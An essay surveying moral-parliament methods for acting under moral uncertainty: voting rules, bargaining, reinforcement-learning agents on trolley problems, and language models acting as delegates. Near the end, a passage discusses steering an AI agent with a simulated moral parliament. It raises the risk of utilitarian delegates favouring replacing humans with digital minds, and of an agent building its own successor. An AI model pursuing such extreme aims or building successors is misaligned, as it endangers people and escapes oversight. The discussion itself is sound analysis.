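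### The donor's choice under proportional chances

In the donor's original problem, each theory scores its own cause at 1 and gathering at 0.7. If she has even credences and a parliament of a hundred delegates, those who vote for their own causes expect 0.5 each. They would each get 0.7 if they all voted for gathering, so they agree to do that and gathering wins.

At a credence of 0.8, the larger bloc expects 0.8 without a deal and refuses to put everything into gathering resources. But it can split its votes, so that 16 of its 80 delegates join the second theory's 20 in voting for gathering and the other 64 vote for the first cause. The larger bloc then expects about 0.89 and the smaller bloc about 0.25, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 without a deal. This split is also the Nash solution measured from the random dictator point. However, the first cause has the most votes, so the donor spends everything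 on it, and the second theory's delegates get nothing even though they expected to gain from the bargain.

Now suppose 40 of the 80 switch instead of 16. Both sides still expect to gain, with expected values of 0.82 and 0.42, but gathering now has 60 votes and wins. The first theory's delegates end up with 0.7, less than they expected without a deal. Newberry and Ord do not specify how delegates share the gains from a deal, and in this example the way they share them determines whether the donor gathers everything or nothing. If the delegates split their votes according to the asymmetric Nash solution, gathering gets the most votes at credences between about 0.26 and 0.74.

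### Other ways of counting votes

Under simple majority rule with no deception, a bloc with 51% of the votes can spend everything on its own cause. Gathering is more likely to win when no theory has a majority. Suppose the donor has credences of 40%, 35% and 25% in three theories, each with its own cause, and would divide next year's 140 equally, giving each cause about 47. Every delegate then ranks gathering second, behind spending on their own theory's cause. In head-to-head votes, gathering beats spending on the first cause 60 to 40, the second 65 to 35 and the third 75 to 25.

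Yet gathering resources loses under plurality voting, in which each delegate votes once and the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates make no deals, the first cause wins with 40 votes. Ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, is even worse for gathering. Every delegate ranks gathering second, so it is eliminated in the first round because it is nobody's favourite. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organisation Rethink Priorities to its software for simulating moral parliaments, describes an option that loses in the same way.

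Approval voting lets each delegate support as many options as it likes. If delegates don't vote tactically or make deals, Newberry and Ord equate it with "my favourite option", which chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Under this rule, Kira chooses the linguine, which she is 50% confident is permissible. Whether approval voting favours gathering depends on how demanding the delegates are. In the donor's two-theory case, every delegate approves of gathering if an option must be 70% as good as their favourite, but none do if the threshold is 80%.

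In range voting, delegates score every option and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord note that this is the same as MEC if the scores are honest, so gathering wins for credences between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.6, gathering gets 70 points and the first cause gets 60. But if the first theory's delegates pretend gathering is worth nothing to them, gathering's total falls to 28.

MacAskill has defended a different method, a credence-weighted Borda count. An option's score under each theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it, and these scores are weighted by credence in the theory. The table compares the methods in two cases. It assumes that delegates under proportional chances voting make the deal given by the asymmetric Nash solution, and that delegates whose cause has been eliminated from a ranked-choice vote abstain from choosing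 among the other causes.

| Voting rule | Two theories (60%, 40%) | Three theories (40%, 35%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no deals | First cause | First cause |
| Ranked choice | First cause | First cause |
| Approval, at 80% of the best option | First cause | First cause |
| Borda count | First cause | Gathering |
| Range voting, honest scores | Gathering | Gathering |
| Proportional chances, with deals | Gathering | Gathering |

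### What gets onto the ballot

Gathering can win only if someone proposes it. Newberry and Ord's delegates are free to do so. But if the donor lists only the two causes and doesn't let her delegates add to them, they can't choose gathering under any voting rule. At even credences, this leaves each delegate 0.2 worse off.

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the donor has credences of 55% and 45% in two theories and uses the Borda count. The first cause scores 0.2 and gathering scores 0, so the first cause wins. If she adds the option of letting the money go to waste, the first cause scores 0.75 and gathering scores 1. Gathering now wins because both theories rank it above two options instead of one.

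The order of votes matters too. Newberry and Ord describe a form of the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dividing gathered money can easily produce such a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and the parliament has three plans for dividing the 140:

| Plan | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 0 |
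| C | 0 | 50 | 90 |

Plan A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. All three plans beat an equal division. If the parliament votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore decides how to divide the money. If C enters last, the first theory gets nothing next year, although it could have had 33 from an equal division of today's 100, so its delegates will vote against gathering, but the other two-thirds will outvote them.

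A parliament that keeps voting on the same question can also waste the resources it has gathered. Suppose it starts with plan A, and each change of plan costs 10, shared equally by the two theories that gain from the change. Majorities still vote to move from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The donor ends up with the original plan, but the first and third theories now get 75 and 35 instead of 90 and 50. Newberry and Ord regard such inconsistency as a major theoretical defect.

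### Agents trained on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built working versions of these procedures in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem and had to balance utilitarianism against a deontological theory.

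They tried two voting systems. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited supply of votes to cast for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn to vote strategically against each other. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.) In variance voting, the theories can't vote strategically, and the program applies MEC with variance normalization.

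One experiment tested whether the agents would compromise. An agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger number, X. The scores were:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agents either pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor glitches. They ignored the compromise of diverting the trolley because the theory with more credence could always get its favourite. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without letting them know which opponent they faced, the agents sometimes compromised. Under variance voting they did so readily whenever the credences were fairly close. If we apply variance voting to a single decision with ten people on the track, diverting wins for credences in utilitarianism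 between about 0.23 and 0.88. (The trained agents measured spread across many situations, so their exact limits would differ.)

Gathering resources for an equal division is a compromise of the same kind, so an agent using Nash voting would probably reject it and one using variance voting would often accept it. But variance voting had another weakness, which Nash voting did not share. When agents using it could also trigger a "doomsday" event that both theories ranked last, they never did, but having the option often changed their choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The event was much worse for utilitarianism than for deontology, so it distorted the result just as the rat study did with Abdullah's grants.

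None of the environments let an agent gather money or other resources. The nearest thing was saving votes. When one voting budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, theories tended to save votes if the first had low stakes. But each theory kept what it saved, so this is little evidence about whether theories would build up a shared fund. The environments were also tiny, the researchers chose the scores and credences, and Nash voting was often unstable in training.

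A later paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), describes a planner that plans whole sequences of actions, which any model of gathering resources would need to do. It ranks theories in order of priority, allowing ties, instead of giving them credences and votes. It also excludes random choices, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, so it couldn't carry out a lottery between causes. In the test case, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla. He needs it at once, because he has only a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next delivery, so the case doesn't test gathering either.

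Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, question whether a theory should have the same credence for every option. In their example, a firefighting robot in a besieged country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. Saving the insulin does more good only if the blockade continues, which the robot can't predict well. So they give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates that option. It seems the same reduction could apply to plans to gather resources for distant purposes, since their value also depends on uncertain predictions.

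Szabo and Modgil prove that with such adjustments, a broad class of rules, including MEC, can reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose one theory scores gathering at 10 and spending at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. At even credences, gathering averages 6 and spending 5. If we cut the first theory's credence to a tenth of its value for gathering only, and rescale the two credences to add up to 1, gathering averages about 2.7 and loses to spending. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it necessarily counts against the adjustments. They did not test the result on delegates.

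### A parliament for dividing donations

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool comes closer to the donor's problem. Users choose how many delegates each worldview has, and the software divides a budget among charitable projects by various methods. In its default settings, the good a project does rises with the square root of its funding.

The methods often disagree. Because returns diminish, even "my favourite theory" spreads the money over several projects. Plurality voting usually gives the same answer as "my favourite theory", since the same budget rarely ranks first under different worldviews when there are so many options. Approval voting tends to spread money more widely, to partly satisfy many worldviews. The Borda count puts everything into one project, but only because the developers limited it to single projects to keep the computation manageable.

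To model bargaining, the tool starts from the Moral Marketplace's default, in which each worldview spends its own share, and searches for deals that benefit every worldview. Rethink Priorities reports that it finds them "somewhat rarely". As a rule of thumb, two worldviews with different favourites can compromise if they share a second choice that both consider more than half as good as their favourite. At a value of 0.7, gathering resources would meet that condition.

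However, the developers did not include saving. Under approval voting, for instance, the tool considers only allocations that spend the whole budget, and it can't model any bargain that extends over time. The guide does describe loans, in which a worldview with an urgent project takes money now and repays it later to a worldview that can wait, much as the poverty and survival delegates did. It also suggests that bets about how the world will turn out might be among the most common moral bargains, but neither loans nor bets have been tested with the tool.

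Saving could change how delegates vote under the tool's default settings. Delegates approve of an allocation if it gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. With square-root returns, a delegate who cares about one project therefore needs 64% of the budget, since √0.64 = 0.8. Two delegates with different projects can't both have 64 of today's 100, but they could both have 70 of next year's 140, so both would approve of gathering resources and dividing them equally. But if the ballot also included gathering resources and giving all 140 to either project, each delegate's ideal would be worth more. An equal division would then provide only 71% of that value, and neither delegate would approve.

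### Do people prefer products or sums?

The experiments in *Intuitions of Compromise* test whether people find the Nash product a natural way to compromise. Participants imagined a health department comparing three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit, and chose the best compromise. In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

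The main comparison used scenarios where the product and the sum favoured different proposals. Without charts, participants chose the proposal with the higher product in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the one with the higher sum in 37. With charts, the share choosing the higher product rose to between 67% and 76%, even with charts that showed each proposal as an area, which makes the one with the larger sum look biggest.

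The responses without charts are weaker evidence of what people prefer than the responses with charts. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it between 64% and 76% of the time.

The researchers put the same questions to several language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, the best performer, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on the main set of scenarios where both formulas agreed, it did better than chance only when its instructions described the product. Smaller models performed closer to chance. All of these models are now old, so the results are little evidence of what current ones would choose.

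Participants in the study could not choose to save or gather resources. They were American adults judging deals between groups of people, and they may judge deals between moral theories differently. The findings are also about how to divide benefits, and someone may like an equal division without wanting to wait a year for more to divide.

### Language models as delegates

In more recent systems, language models speak for ethical theories. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes one called ADEPT, in which OpenAI's o3 model plays all six members of a panel. Some members represent theories, such as consequentialism and virtue ethics, and others represent people with a stake in the decision, such as an intensive-care nurse. The members make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in secret.

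Zohny gave two panels the same four rules for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients who needed them. The second panel had a Kantian and a legal adviser in place of the first panel's Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist. Both panels chose to rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a weighted lottery, but the arguments and voting coalitions changed, as did the final positions of the four members who sat on both panels.

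Zohny takes this as evidence that the choice of panel members can change the outcome of a debate. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since there were only two debates and the model was set to vary its answers. Unlike a moral parliament, ADEPT gives each member one vote regardless of the credence in its theory, and has the members choose from a fixed list. None of the four rules lets the hospitals save anything for later.

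Other projects show why it may be hard to make a language model a faithful delegate. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a classroom discussion system, found that simply telling a model to take a deontological perspective often led to vague answers, so the system gave each model a character instead, such as a philosophy student with a background in political science. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models' moral judgments alone and after group discussion, and found that discussion made them more utilitarian. If the same thing happened in a parliament, delegates for other theories might give way because they had stopped representing their theories, not because they had been offered a good deal.

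A single model can also simulate the whole negotiation. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), the researchers prompt a model to list everyone involved in a situation, work out how they would bargain for mutual benefit, and give a yes-or-no answer. The bargainers are the people affected, not ethical theories, and the method doesn't test whether they would save resources.

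Some AI safety researchers have suggested steering an AI agent with an automated moral parliament, which the agent would simulate. In one example, utilitarians have 40% of the delegates, and Kantians and virtue ethicists have 30% each. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. The Kantians would oppose killing humans but care less about making them happy. The two groups could agree that the agent must keep humans alive and make their lives as good as possible.

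Supporters of the idea think it would make catastrophe less likely, because the agent wouldn't take one set of values to an extreme. They don't think it would guarantee a good outcome, and they would combine it with other safeguards. Their caution seems right, because utilitarians with 60% of the delegates wouldn't need to make this deal under majority rule, and keeping the ensemble stable would still be a problem if the agent could build its own successor. The illustration also doesn't include a vote on whether the agent should gather more resources.

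### The missing experiment

None of these experiments let delegates choose between spending shared resources now and gathering more for later. A simple test could give two delegates a budget of 100 and let them spend it on either cause or leave it to grow to 140. Researchers could vary the credences, the growth rate and how much is lost by waiting. They could also compare dividing the budget next year equally, by credence, or on terms the delegates negotiate in advance. Credences of 60% and 40% would be a good starting point, because the voting rules in the earlier table give different results there.

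Some trials should include another compromise worth as much to each delegate as gathering resources, such as a shared cause that both value at 0.7. If delegates chose it just as often, their support for gathering would reflect a preference for compromise in general rather than for resources in particular. Other trials should leave gathering off the ballot but allow new proposals, to test whether delegates propose it themselves.

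Rethink Priorities' developers could run a basic version by adding a second year and letting unspent money grow. With language models as delegates, researchers would need to repeat the discussion many times and check privately, before and after each one, that every delegate still ranked the options as its theory does. A second session, after the money had grown and the credences had changed, would test whether the delegates kept their agreement.
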